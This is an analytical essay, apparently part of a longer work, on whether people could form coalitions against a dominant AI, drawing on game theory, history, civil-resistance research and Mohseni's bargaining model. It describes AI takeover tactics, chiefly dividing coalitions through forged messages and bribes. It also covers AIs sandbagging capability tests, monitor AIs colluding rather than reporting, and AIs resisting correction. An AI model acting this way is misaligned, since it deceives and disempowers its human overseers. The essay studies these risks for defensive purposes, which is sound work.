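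Qi had passed the buck, which means leaving others to resist a common enemy. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks* (1990), tried to predict when states do this. If leaders believe that defenders have the advantage, they expect the front-line states to hold out for a long time, and they wait. If they believe that attackers have the advantage, they fear that an ally's quick defeat will doom them too, so they follow even a reckless ally into war. Christensen and Snyder attributed the rush to war in 1914 to leaders' belief that attackers had the advantage, and the slow response to Hitler in the 1930s to the belief that defenders did. In 1939 Stalin made a pact with Hitler and left Britain and France to fight him. France collapsed within weeks of being invaded, and the Soviet Union then had to face most of the German army without a western front to divert German troops.

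Kaufman and colleagues offer several other reasons why balancing might fail. States often can't tell who the main threat is, especially when several of them want to dominate. Balancing against an old leader can also help a new one to power. Around 200 BC, several Greek states asked Rome for help against the kings of Macedon and Syria. Rome helped, and within about sixty years it controlled Greece.

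The project concluded that one state was most likely to dominate when it could govern what it conquered, so that each conquest added to its strength, and when no new powers entered from outside. Europe had avoided domination partly because Russia and later the United States joined its conflicts from the edge.

Both conditions look bad for a coalition against AI. Empires have struggled to find enough loyal governors, and distant provinces were expensive to control. An AI could use copies of itself as governors, and distance would hardly matter to it. And if the contest covers the whole world, no new power like America can come in from outside. The nearest equivalent would be a new AI, built by people who still had the computers to train one, and they would need good reason to believe it would take their side.

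### Ten agents, of whom six must resist

Buck-passing doesn't require stupidity or cowardice. A small game shows how sensible agents can fail to do what they would all like to see done. Suppose ten agents face a stronger one, which backs down only if at least six of them resist. Resisting costs each resister 1, whether or not it works. If it works, all ten gain 3, including those who stayed at home. What each agent gets depends on how many of the other nine resist:

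| How many others resist | Result of resisting | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | −1 | 0 |
| Exactly five | 2 | 0 |
| Six or more | 2 | 3 |

If an agent expects nobody else to resist, he stays out, because resisting alone would lose him 1 and achieve nothing. When all ten think this way, nobody resists, and nobody can do better by changing only his own choice, which economists call an equilibrium. It is a bad one, because if six agents resisted successfully, all ten would gain 3 and the six would each lose 1, for a net gain of 24 to the group.

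"Exactly six resist" is also an equilibrium. The coalition would lose without any one of the six, so a member who quit would save 1 but lose 3. The other four get 3 without resisting and would get only 2 if they joined. No other number above zero is stable. With one to five resisters the coalition loses anyway, and with seven or more it would still win if one left, so in both cases each resister would gain 1 by quitting.

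There are 210 ways to choose six agents out of ten, and every agent prefers the ones that leave him out. So even if all ten want to avoid the bad equilibrium, they have to agree on which six will resist. The six also have to trust each other. Suppose nobody else will step in if one of them drops out. If a member thinks the other five will all stand firm with probability *q*, he expects a payoff of 3*q* − 1 from resisting and 0 from quitting, so he resists only if *q* is more than one third.

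That is hard to reach. If he thinks each of the others is 90 per cent reliable, independently of the rest, then *q* = 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and he resists. If he thinks each is 75 per cent reliable, *q* falls to about 0.24 and he quits. A moderate loss of trust can therefore destroy the coalition even if its enemy hasn't bribed or hurt anyone.

The strong party can also bribe five of the ten people, which leaves too few to make up the six needed. Bribing just one of the six resisters may not be enough, since an outsider could take his place and gain 2. It is therefore safer for the strong party to start with the four outsiders, who were going to stay out anyway and will promise to do so for very little as long as they expect the six to win. It then offers one of the six slightly more than the 2 he would get by resisting. If the outsiders foresee this, they may want as much as 3 each, but the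 bribes still total only about 14, while the group loses 24.

Dividing the weaker parties can cost even less. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in 2007, in a model of bribing voters, that a briber can sometimes get what he wants for almost nothing. In this game, the strong party could promise five agents: "If you stay out and exactly five others resist, so that you would have made the difference, I'll pay you a little more than 2." In every other case, the agent prefers to stay out even without being paid, so staying out is now his best choice whatever the others do. All five stay out, the remaining five see that they can't succeed, and nobody resists. The strong party owes nothing, because payment was due only if exactly five agents resisted.

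Members can protect themselves by making conditional pledges, with each promising to resist only if at least five others have promised too. This removes the fear of resisting alone, but each agent may still hope that six others will sign so that it doesn't have to. Members can also hide who resists. Secret ballots make votes harder to buy because the buyer can't check how people voted. Secrecy would likewise make it harder for a dominant AI to buy off members, but it also stops them from checking on one another.

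Solidarity can give selfish agents a reason to resist. If five agents will resist whatever happens, a sixth gains 2 by joining them, because that turns failure into success. Five loyal agents can therefore be enough to start a winning coalition, just as five bought ones are enough to prevent it. The five uncommitted agents still have to settle who will be the sixth. If they can't talk and each decides at random, with a probability of joining that leaves none of them a reason to change it, there is about a 25 per cent chance that nobody joins.

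In real conflicts, nobody knows the payoffs or exactly how many agents are needed. Some people enjoy resisting, or hate the enemy too much to care what they lose. The game is still useful because it shows that a strong party may not have to defeat all ten agents, or even six.

### How hunter-gatherers hold down a bully

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought that people had solved this problem long before there were states. Many hunter-gatherer bands have no chief who can give orders. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), Boehm argued that this is deliberate. Some people in every band would like to dominate, but the others combine to stop them. Some scholars had instead explained the lack of chiefs by the bands' way of life, since people who move often and store little food have little to control. In Boehm's view, these bands still have a hierarchy, but the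 ordinary members are on top, much as Callicles complained they were in Athens.

Boehm compared reports on several dozen small societies and found that they used similar methods against men who boasted or gave orders, usually starting with the mildest. People first criticise such a man or laugh at him. If he persists, they ignore his instructions, and later they may shun him or move away without him. In extreme cases they kill him. Boehm drew on the work of Richard Lee, whom the !Kung of the Kalahari told about a man called /Twi who had killed several people. The community ambushed him in daylight and shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, both men and women stabbed his body with spears.

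The spearing at the end has a strategic purpose. If everyone takes part, nobody benefits from the killing without helping, and the dead man's relatives can't single out one killer for revenge. A milder punishment, such as laughing at someone, takes so little effort and risk that hardly anyone has a reason to leave it to others.

Weapons also help the weak against the strong. James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, pointed out that any man there could shoot another who was asleep or ambush one who was alone in the bush. Hobbes's point that even the weakest man can kill the strongest holds almost exactly in such a band.

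Critics have questioned how much Boehm's evidence proves. Anthropologists observed these societies in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, after farmers and colonial governments had pushed many of them onto poor land, so they may be an unreliable guide to how people lived 20,000 years ago. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that early societies were probably much more varied and that some were settled and unequal. David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), admired Boehm's account of how people resist domination but objected to his assumption that nearly all people lived as equals until farming. Even in the bands Boehm described, equality was often mainly among adult men, and outside observers can't easily tell whether a band is equal because its members keep it so or because it has little worth fighting over.

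These criticisms damage Boehm's claims about human evolution more than his claim that such coalitions can work. The second claim requires only that some bands have restrained some bullies, and there is good evidence that they have. It is harder to say whether a coalition would work against a dominant AI, because a band has advantages over a bully that people may not have over an AI. The band's members know the bully personally and talk every day. They usually act at his first boast, when he has no followers and is easy to stop, and he is vulnerable when he sleeps. They were also in the habit of restraining bullies before he became a problem, so nobody has to organise a coalition in an emergency.

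### Cortés and his allies

When the Spanish conquered Mexico, the potential victims of this new power did not unite against it. Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The strongest power in central Mexico was an alliance of three cities, led by the Mexica (usually called the Aztecs) of Tenochtitlan. The alliance ruled millions of people, but by 1521 Tenochtitlan was in ruins.

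Many of those who destroyed the Aztec empire were other Mexicans. Tlaxcala, a confederation to the east, had held out for decades against the Aztecs, who had surrounded it and cut off its trade in salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first, found they couldn't easily beat him, and decided to use him. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could have killed them. Aztec envoys offered Tlaxcala peace and an alliance. Its leaders argued about the offer and turned it down.

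The Aztecs also asked the Tarascan kingdom in the west, another old enemy, for help and got none there either. Part of the ruling family of Texcoco, one of the three allied cities, defected to the Spaniards. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people, including the new Aztec emperor. When Cortés returned to besiege the city in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Mexican allies. The Tarascans submitted to Spain soon after Tenochtitlan fell.

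The Tlaxcalans' decision was reasonable given what they knew, and it was not treason. They had no reason to feel solidarity with the Aztecs as fellow "Indians", a category the Spaniards had brought with them. They were balancing against the power that threatened them most, as Walt would predict. They later testified that Cortés had also promised them a share of the spoils and freedom from tribute, so Schweller's motive, the hope of gain, was present too. But their decision helped a more dangerous power replace the Aztecs, much as the Greeks' appeal had helped Rome.

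Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, used this history in a 2020 essay called *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. His other cases were Francisco Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized several of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo argued that a small group with somewhat better technology and more cunning can take over a large region within a few years, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's wealth and soldiers. Afonso's case matters to the argument because the peoples he fought already had guns and had long been exposed to the same diseases as his men. So an AI might be able to take over by exploiting existing divisions, even if it isn't vastly superior to everyone combined.

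Historians would qualify this story. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attacked the idea that a handful of Spaniards carried out the conquest alone, and pointed out that it took far longer than the conquerors claimed. The last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. Ross Hassig has described the fall of Tenochtitlan as largely a war among Mexicans, in which the Spaniards' weapons broke the enemy's lines and their allies did most of the fighting. Camilla Townsend thinks some of her colleagues have gone too far in playing down technology. She argues that steel, horses and ships that could bring more men gave the Spaniards a real advantage, and that the Mexicans who joined them understood this.

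Kokotajlo's examples are also famous because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men ashore in Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Someone who studied only Narváez would think that small groups of invaders posed little threat. A fair estimate of an AI's chances would have to count the failures too, and nobody has a complete list of them.

The historians' corrections weaken the conquest as an example of a few beating many, but they make it more useful as a warning about coalitions. If native armies did most of the fighting, a newcomer can win without being stronger than everyone together, provided the others hate or fear each other more than they fear it. Any large group of people today has many quarrels of this kind. But Cortés depended on his allies' soldiers and food to the end, and an AI that depended on human allies in the same way would have to keep them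 reasonably happy for as long as it needed them.

### What a persuasive or hidden AI could change

The members of the successful coalitions in this history could see the threat, had time to respond, and could talk to each other without the enemy controlling the conversation. A coalition against an AI might have all of these advantages, but a capable AI would have good reasons to remove them.

Walt's theory depends on how threatening a power looks, but an AI might conceal three of his four factors: its total power, offensive capability and intentions. Even human intentions are hard to read. Robert Kaufman thought the democracies' slow response to Hitler was evidence against Walt. Walt replied that Hitler's aims were still ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. If Walt is right, the democracies united once the threat was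 clear, but that was too late for Czechoslovakia. A misaligned AI could behave helpfully for years, and anyone who called it a threat would seem to be unfairly attacking a useful product.

A large AI needs data centres and a lot of electricity, and outsiders can measure both, but they can't so easily tell what the AI would do with them. So a sensible coalition would respond to capability without waiting for proof of bad intentions, much as a band of foragers responds to a member's first boast. The drawback is that it would sometimes restrict a safe AI, and the people who profited from that AI would object.

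Time has mattered at least as much. Britain and the continental monarchies needed seven coalitions and more than twenty years to defeat revolutionary France and Napoleon. They lost several wars but had time to learn from them and try again, so they didn't have to get everything right the first time. An AI that won within a few weeks of its first open act would give its opponents only one attempt, and they would spend much of it finding out who was on their side. Agreements made beforehand would help, because members could act without bargaining first.

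An AI would probably differ most from earlier conquerors in its means of communication. Cortés learned about the quarrels of central Mexico largely through Malintzin, a captive woman who spoke Nahuatl and Maya. An AI that handled people's messages could learn about millions of quarrels and write a different, plausible message to each party. In the game with ten agents, it would only have to lower each member's trust in the others from 90 to 75 per cent. Forged messages might do that, and so might true ones if some members really were thinking about leaving. Once people know forgery is easy, they may also stop believing genuine promises, which has the same effect.

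People could meet in person, use couriers or agree on passwords in advance. These methods are slow, but they would let a small group keep its agreements. They would be much less useful to a coalition of several billion people, most of whom will never meet. A coalition that large would need trusted representatives, and the AI could corrupt a few hundred representatives more easily than it could persuade everyone they speak for. Qin did something similar when it paid Qi's minister instead of trying to win over Qi's people.

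The AI would have one real weakness in dividing coalitions, because a bribe works only if the recipient believes it will be paid. An AI with no regard for humans has no reason to pay its helpers after it has won, whereas Cortés's allies could at least hope that he would need them again. Anyone who knows this should refuse a bribe that is to be paid later. The zero-cost bribe in Dal Bó's style is especially weak here, because an agent who thought he might be pivotal would ask who could make the AI keep its promise.

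But the AI could provide money, medicine or help against a rival in advance, and then its later honesty would matter less. It could also keep its word in many small deals to build a reputation, or never mention what the deals were for. Someone who accepts a cure for his daughter's illness in return for leaving a server running may not think he has changed sides. A coalition can warn its members about such offers, but it would keep those members more easily if it could match some of the offers.

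## What the weak can withhold from the strong

A united coalition still needs a way to affect the strong party. It can fight or refuse to do what the strong party needs. If a dominant AI can't run for long without repairs, electricity and new chips that only people provide, those people have leverage over it even if they would lose any fight.

### Why rulers need the people they rule

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, the American political scientist Gene Sharp argues that rulers have no power of their own. He points out that a ruler has to direct other people's behaviour, draw on large resources, punish disobedience and run a bureaucracy, and can do none of this alone. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* lists the sources of power Sharp identified: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, material resources, sanctions (the means of punishment) and intangible factors, such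 as a habit of obedience. All of these depend on people's cooperation, even punishment, which needs police and jailers who follow orders.

If Sharp is right, subjects can bring down a ruler by withdrawing their cooperation. Germans did this in March 1920, when Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with the help of mutinous troops. Workers went on strike and cut off the city's gas, water and electricity. Many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. Kapp had more guns in Berlin than his opponents, but he gave up after about four days.

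Sharp's theory works less well when the strong party wants something other than obedience. In the 1830s the state of Georgia wanted the Cherokees' land and had little use for their labour. The Cherokees won a case in the Supreme Court, and most of them refused to leave. Their chief, John Ross, took Congress a petition with more than 15,000 names. In 1838 soldiers rounded them up and marched them west, and thousands died. A Cherokee strike would have done Georgia almost no harm. A dominant AI that wanted people's land and power stations, and could run them itself, would be in Georgia's position.

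### How often refusal has worked

Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result.

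Stephan and Chenoweth think that more people will join a campaign that doesn't involve killing, and that violence against unarmed people often backfires on the government. When governments responded with violence, nonviolent campaigns were about six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. Large-scale defections by the security forces made success more than four times as likely. But nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on whether soldiers defected, which surprised Stephan and Chenoweth.

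Stephan and Chenoweth's success rate for nonviolent campaigns is probably too high, because campaigns that a government crushes at the start often leave no record. They call this the major limitation of their study. It affects their data on violent campaigns too, because the main source for those left out conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), Alexei Anisin added nineteenth-century cases and others that earlier researchers had missed, and put the nonviolent success rate at 48 per cent. He also argued that researchers had paid too little attention to unarmed violence, such as rioting, in movements they called nonviolent. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, a reply to Anisin, accepts that some of his points are valuable but disagrees with others.

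An article in the magazine Convergence points out that the link between nonviolence and success in these data depends on movement size, and that many of the participation figures are close to guesswork. This weakens the case for nonviolence as such but fits Sharp's theory quite well, since a larger movement can withhold more. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth has found that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do.

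Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that the success rate of nonviolent revolutions fell from as high as 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent since 2010. Violent revolutions did worse, at 8 per cent. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a research group at Harvard, reports that movements demanding democracy have lost about 90 per cent of the time since 2010.

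Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth mostly attributes the decline to the movements themselves. Peak participation in the average campaign fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Recent movements also rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, adds that leaders who undermine democracy are often popular, and that voters in divided countries are reluctant to join the other party in opposing them. A coalition against a popular AI would have the same difficulty.

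Every ruler in the data was human and relied on human soldiers and officials, some of whom could change their minds, so these figures don't estimate the chances of a strike against an AI. Stephan and Chenoweth concede that their argument may depend on "social distance", because a movement may have less leverage over opponents who differ from it in language, religion or culture. The distance between people and an AI could be much larger, and an AI that used copies of itself as police would have no human officers for protesters to win over.

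### Losing leverage without a fight

People could also lose their leverage before any AI turned against them. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work, pays the taxes and guards the border, the government loses much less by ignoring its citizens.

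Something like this seems to happen in oil-rich countries. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make governments less democratic, partly because a government funded by oil revenue has less need to tax its citizens and so less need to answer to them.

Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in catastrophe even without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile system. A coalition would find it hard to oppose because there is no single opponent to unite against. Employers save money by replacing workers, and their customers get lower prices. By the time people want to strike, employers may have replaced so many workers that a strike would no longer hurt anyone.

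*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. This assumption is doubtful because mass unemployment could lead to riots, new laws or an economic collapse, any of which might slow AI down, and people would still have votes for a while. But these reactions protect people only if they come soon enough. For example, workers can stop the economy by striking when AI does a tenth of the work, but not once it does nearly all of it.

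### A bargain with an AI that doesn't care

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) uses a model of bargaining to work out how much an AI has to need people before they can get a good deal from it. He is testing the hope that, whatever the AI's goals are, humans and AI will both stay better off than they would be without each other because each needs the other.

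In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. Three numbers matter most:

- *θ* is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. At *θ* = 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at *θ* = 1 it needs nobody.
- *γ* is the cost humans can impose on the AI if they fail to agree, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human cooperation.
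- *x*ₕ is the share humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.

Humans had all the resources before AI, but they may now need much less to be as well off, because AI can make their resources more productive. Mohseni models human welfare as 1 − e⁻ˢˣ, where *x* is the share of resources humans hold and *s* is the productivity of those resources. Both were 1 before AI, so the share humans need to restore their old level of welfare is *x*ₕ = 1/*s*. If AI makes their resources five times as productive, they need a share of 0.2.

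Let *κ* be what the AI could produce with everything and with human help. If it makes a deal, it gets *κ*(1 − *x*). If it doesn't, it works alone and suffers whatever damage humans can do, so it gets *κ*(*θ* − *γ*). An AI that cares nothing for people prefers the deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ* − *γ*, which means that *x* must be less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*. Humans need more than *x*ₕ. A deal can satisfy both sides only if

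*x*ₕ < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

Mohseni assumes here that *γ* is no larger than *θ*. Humans also need a minimum share to keep working and maintain their institutions, and a deal is certain to be possible only if that share is below the same limit. In the table, that share is 0.05, which is too small to matter. *x*ₕ is 0.2 throughout, and the AI could at first produce 100.

| Situation | What the AI gets without a deal | Human share must be below | Can humans get more than 0.2? |
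|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* = 0.7, *γ* = 0 | 70 | 0.30 | Yes |
| *θ* = 0.9, *γ* = 0 | 90 | 0.10 | No |
| *θ* = 0.9, *γ* = 0.15 | 90 − 15 = 75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| *θ* = 0.9, capability triples, damage still 15 | 270 − 15 = 255 | 0.15 | No |

The first two rows show that a more independent AI has less reason to share. In the third, humans regain the deal by threatening to destroy 15 units of output. In the last, the AI could produce 300 units, so the same threat covers a smaller share of its potential output. *γ* falls from 0.15 to 0.05, which is too low to secure the deal.

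When *γ* is 0, *κ* cancels out of the comparison. An AI that becomes a thousand times as capable gains a thousand times as much from human help, provided it still needs that help as much as before. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much AI depends on people as well as what it can do. A report that AI could now repair its own data centres might be worse news than a record score on a mathematics test.

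The deal in the third row also leaves the AI worse off than it would be without humans. If humans take 0.22, the AI keeps 78 units instead of 90, so Mohseni doesn't count this as a relationship that benefits both sides. The AI would have a good reason to disarm people, or to strike first as Hobbes would expect, if it could do so for less than the 12 units it would gain.

The last row assumes that the damage people can do stays fixed while the AI grows. That would be roughly true of a threat to blow up one factory. But if people could switch off 15 per cent of the machines the AI runs on, it would lose about 15 per cent of its output however much those machines produced, and *γ* would stay at 0.15. A coalition should therefore prefer control over a part of everything the AI uses, such as its electricity, to the power to do a fixed amount of damage. But a more capable AI will probably be better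 at building power stations that nobody else can switch off.

### Why being needed isn't enough

Cotton planters in the American South depended almost entirely on enslaved workers, yet those workers got little more than they needed to survive and work. The planters had armed patrols and the law on their side, and slaves who refused to work could expect a whipping or worse.

Mohseni gets a similar result from his model when the AI can produce nothing without people (*θ* = 0). Many deals would leave both sides better off than without each other. But an AI with enough bargaining power, which might come from patience or speed, can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It then gives people either the least they will accept or the least that keeps them working, whichever is more.

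Suppose *x*ₕ is 0.2 and people would lose 80 per cent of their former welfare if the talks failed, perhaps because the AI already ran their farms and hospitals. They need a share of 0.05 to keep working, which gives them about 35 per cent of their former welfare under Mohseni's formula. They would accept it, because refusing would leave them with 20 per cent.

Mohseni also tried his model on thousands of randomly chosen settings. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining with an AI that didn't care about people produced one in only 37 per cent. The difference was due to the AI's bargaining power. He warns that these percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

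A coalition could improve its position by making a breakdown less painful for people. Trade unions keep strike funds for this reason. The equivalent here would be stores of food, along with hospitals and power grids that still work without AI. In the model, having less to lose from a breakdown never reduces people's share and often increases it. Such preparations are expensive and would look wasteful in any year without a crisis, so governments may well neglect them.

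### Who controls what the AI needs

Even an input that the AI badly needs gives its suppliers no leverage if they compete. Suppose an AI needs technicians and could hire them from any of ten identical countries, each of which would have a welfare of 10 without a deal. One country demands enough to raise its welfare to 60. Another offers to accept 50, a third 40, and so on down to 10. Mohseni proves that each country then ends up with only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI depends on the work.

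Suppliers who control the input jointly can avoid this because nobody is left to undercut them. The ten countries could agree not to send technicians for less than 60, and the AI would have to pay that if the work was worth that much to it. The agreement would be hard to keep, since each country could still profit by secretly accepting less while the others held out. Members of the oil cartel OPEC have often pumped more than they had agreed to. Joint control is easier when there are few suppliers. For years the Dutch company ASML was the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and governments have found its exports much easier to control than the work of millions of programmers.

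But control by a few suppliers protects those few first. Mohseni calculates an example in which 5 per cent of people control what the AI depends on, such as computing. The number *α* measures how much the AI cares about people, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (about nothing else). Even if *α* is 0, the 5 per cent stay better off than before AI until *θ* passes 0.92. For the other 95 per cent to stay better off too, *α* must be at least 0.81 when *θ* is only 0.5, and at least 0.96 when *θ* is 0.9.

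Most people in this example are in trouble long before the chip owners notice anything wrong. But this result depends on Mohseni's assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more if the talks failed. When he gives them the same bargaining power and losses as the small group, they need no concern from the AI at *θ* = 0.5. A coalition that controlled chips for everyone's benefit could try to create those conditions by sharing its income and reserves. If it didn't share them, most people would depend on its members' goodwill instead of the AI's.

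If several AIs want human help and only one can have it, they bid against each other, and the human share rises. But no AI will bid more than the help is worth, so the share can't rise above 1 − *θ*. With *θ* at 0.9, people get at most 0.1, which is half of what they need in the example.

### Acting while the leverage lasts

People who expect to lose their leverage may prefer to stop the AI's development while they still can. In Mohseni's two-stage model, humans and the AI first reach an agreement, and humans then decide whether to let the AI become more capable and independent. They refuse if they expect worse terms later. Both sides may lose as a result, because a more capable AI could have produced enough to make everyone better off.

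In one of his examples, these wasteful halts occurred in 65 per cent of the later situations when the AI cared nothing for people, but in 86 per cent when *α* was 0.8. The rate was higher because a fairly kind AI gives people such good terms at first that they have more to lose by going on. The halts disappeared only when *α* rose just above 0.995.

A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem, because people could let it grow without fearing for their share. But the promise would have to bind the AI even though it might later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. People would also have to bargain over the terms, and they will get better ones while they can still stop the AI. Mohseni therefore advises building such arrangements early.

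People also have to know how capable the AI is. Mohseni shows that a highly capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. If a test catches 30 per cent of the AIs that hide their ability, hiding is worthwhile for an AI that loses less by it than 70 per cent of what it gains by continuing to operate. Well-meaning AIs also hide their ability because they too want to continue, so an AI caught hiding is no more likely to be misaligned than other highly capable AIs. The result holds only if highly capable AIs are rare enough for people to keep trusting AIs that look weak.

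This is a problem for a coalition that responds to capability without waiting for proof of bad intentions. Mohseni recommends against basing a decision to stop an AI on capability alone. A coalition could also rely more on measures that are harder to fake than test scores, such as how many chips and how much electricity an AI uses.

### When only the AI's goals are left

Once the AI needs nobody and nobody can hurt it, *θ* is 1 and *γ* is 0. Every unit of resources that people keep is then a loss to an AI that doesn't care about them, and their welfare depends on *α*. With *x*ₕ at 0.2 and *κ* at 100, Mohseni's formula requires *α* to be above about 0.97. If *κ* triples, the requirement rises to about 0.99. These figures depend on how one measures human welfare against the AI's output, so the upward direction means more than the exact values. The requirement approaches perfect alignment because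 Mohseni assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that as it becomes more capable, it values extra resources more and more compared with people. If its goals can be satisfied, moderate concern for people may be enough.

Concern for people also has to survive competition between versions of the AI. Suppose well-aligned versions leave a fifth of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and each version grows in proportion to what it keeps. The misaligned versions will spread unless someone punishes them enough to cancel their advantage. If monitors catch 60 per cent of the misaligned versions and take half the resources of each one caught, those versions lose 30 per cent on average, which is more than the 20 per cent they save, so they die out. If monitors catch only 30 per cent, the average loss is 15 per cent and the misaligned versions take over.

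The danger is greater if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report other misaligned AIs. In this example, with a detection rate of 60 per cent when all the monitors are honest, misaligned versions die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

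One generous AI can't make up for others that care too little about people. When several AIs care about people to different degrees, each would rather leave the giving to the others. The most generous AI gives first and so grows more slowly than the rest. If even one AI with resources of its own cares too little, people eventually fall to their old level of welfare or below it. Selection need not work this way in practice, because developers choose which systems to copy and which to retire, much as farmers breed animals. Mohseni reasonably counts these choices as a form of punishment, but they help only while developers can tell which systems care more about people.

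### Objections to the model

Much of the argument rests on Mohseni's unproven assumption that AI will become more independent of people as it becomes more capable. He accepts that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, as they have after earlier inventions. In that case *θ* might never reach 1, and people could keep some leverage indefinitely. His model also usually treats humanity and AI as single parties, although neither is likely to bargain as one.

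The economics writer Noah Smith has argued from comparative advantage that people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him because typing would take time from her legal work. If the supply of AI is limited, it should likewise concentrate on the tasks where it is most valuable and leave others to people. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something. They also have to add more than they need to take, so 1 − *θ* must be greater than *x*ₕ. Smith himself makes an exception for a world in which AI could use the energy that keeps people alive to run more computers. American horses added something too, but the number of horses and mules fell by more than half once farmers had tractors.

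Other critics might point to very unequal partnerships in nature, such as the one between our cells and the mitochondria that produce energy inside them. Mitochondria were once free-living bacteria and have survived inside much larger hosts for more than a billion years. Mohseni answers that the hosts still need them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Domestic animals have become numerous, but their owners decide how they breed and when they die, and few people would want to be in that position.

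A more hopeful objection is that AI could make the economy so rich that supporting people would take only a small share of its resources. If AI made human resources twenty times as productive instead of five, *x*ₕ would fall to 0.05, and a deal would be possible even at *θ* = 0.9. But if the AI needed no help from people, the small share alone would give an uncaring AI no reason to support them. People also need some land and food, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

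An AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone, and Mohseni agrees that they would then be no worse off than before. But this would require the AI to want nothing they have, including their land and energy, and it could harm them without violence by outbidding them for both. The commentator Matthew Barnett argues that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people. Mohseni accepts this for people who care only about consumption, but thinks that many also want to be able to correct the AI. An uncaring AI would resist correction even if its goals were limited, because correction might change those goals. In the terms of the Melian choice, limited goals might let people survive without giving them control.

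The last objection is that laws could protect people even after they lost their leverage. Some legal scholars hope that AIs with legal rights would keep trading peacefully with humans. Mohseni replies that a party respects such an arrangement only while it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and that an AI gains nothing from trading with people once it no longer needs them. A law could still bind the AI if someone else were strong enough to enforce it. By then the enforcer would probably have to be another AI, and people's safety would depend on whether that AI cared about them.

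## Whether weaker AI systems would side with humans or with other AIs

An AI that doesn't care about people could still defend their rights if it gained more from that than from helping to rob them. This could matter in a multipolar scenario, where there are several powerful AI systems or AI-equipped actors and none controls the rest. AIs whose goals conflict with ours may well have goals that conflict with each other's, so people might win some of them over. But the AIs might also settle their differences and divide up what people own. The behaviour of today's AI agents in groups gives some hints about which is more likely, but nobody has yet seen a system choose sides in a contest for control of the world, so most of the debate relies on theory and historical comparisons.

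### Enemies who combine against the weak

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that people couldn't play powerful AIs off against each other even if the AIs were enemies. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of what people can do.) He points out that powerful people who hate each other often exploit the weak together, as oligarchs do to their country's population and rival empires did to the peoples they colonised. He attributes this to better communication, not loyalty. The powerful negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak, which gives them more chances to change a bargain in their own favour.

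Ruthenis imagines two industrial nations, enemies for generations, that both want the land of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever tribesman offers to help one nation find minerals and trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good and the nation considers it seriously, but before its envoys see him again, they meet the enemy many times to argue about territory and trade. At one meeting they score a point by hinting that the tribe dislikes the enemy. The enemy begins to suspect a trap, which makes the trap less valuable. After a few more hints, both nations know what the tribesman is planning. The enemy then makes a counter-offer better than anything he could propose, even if he were invited to the talks, and the two nations cheat him together.

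The tribesman's offer loses value with each meeting held without him, even though neither nation sets out to betray the tribe. Something similar happened in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, when European powers, several of them bitter rivals, agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African ruler at the table.

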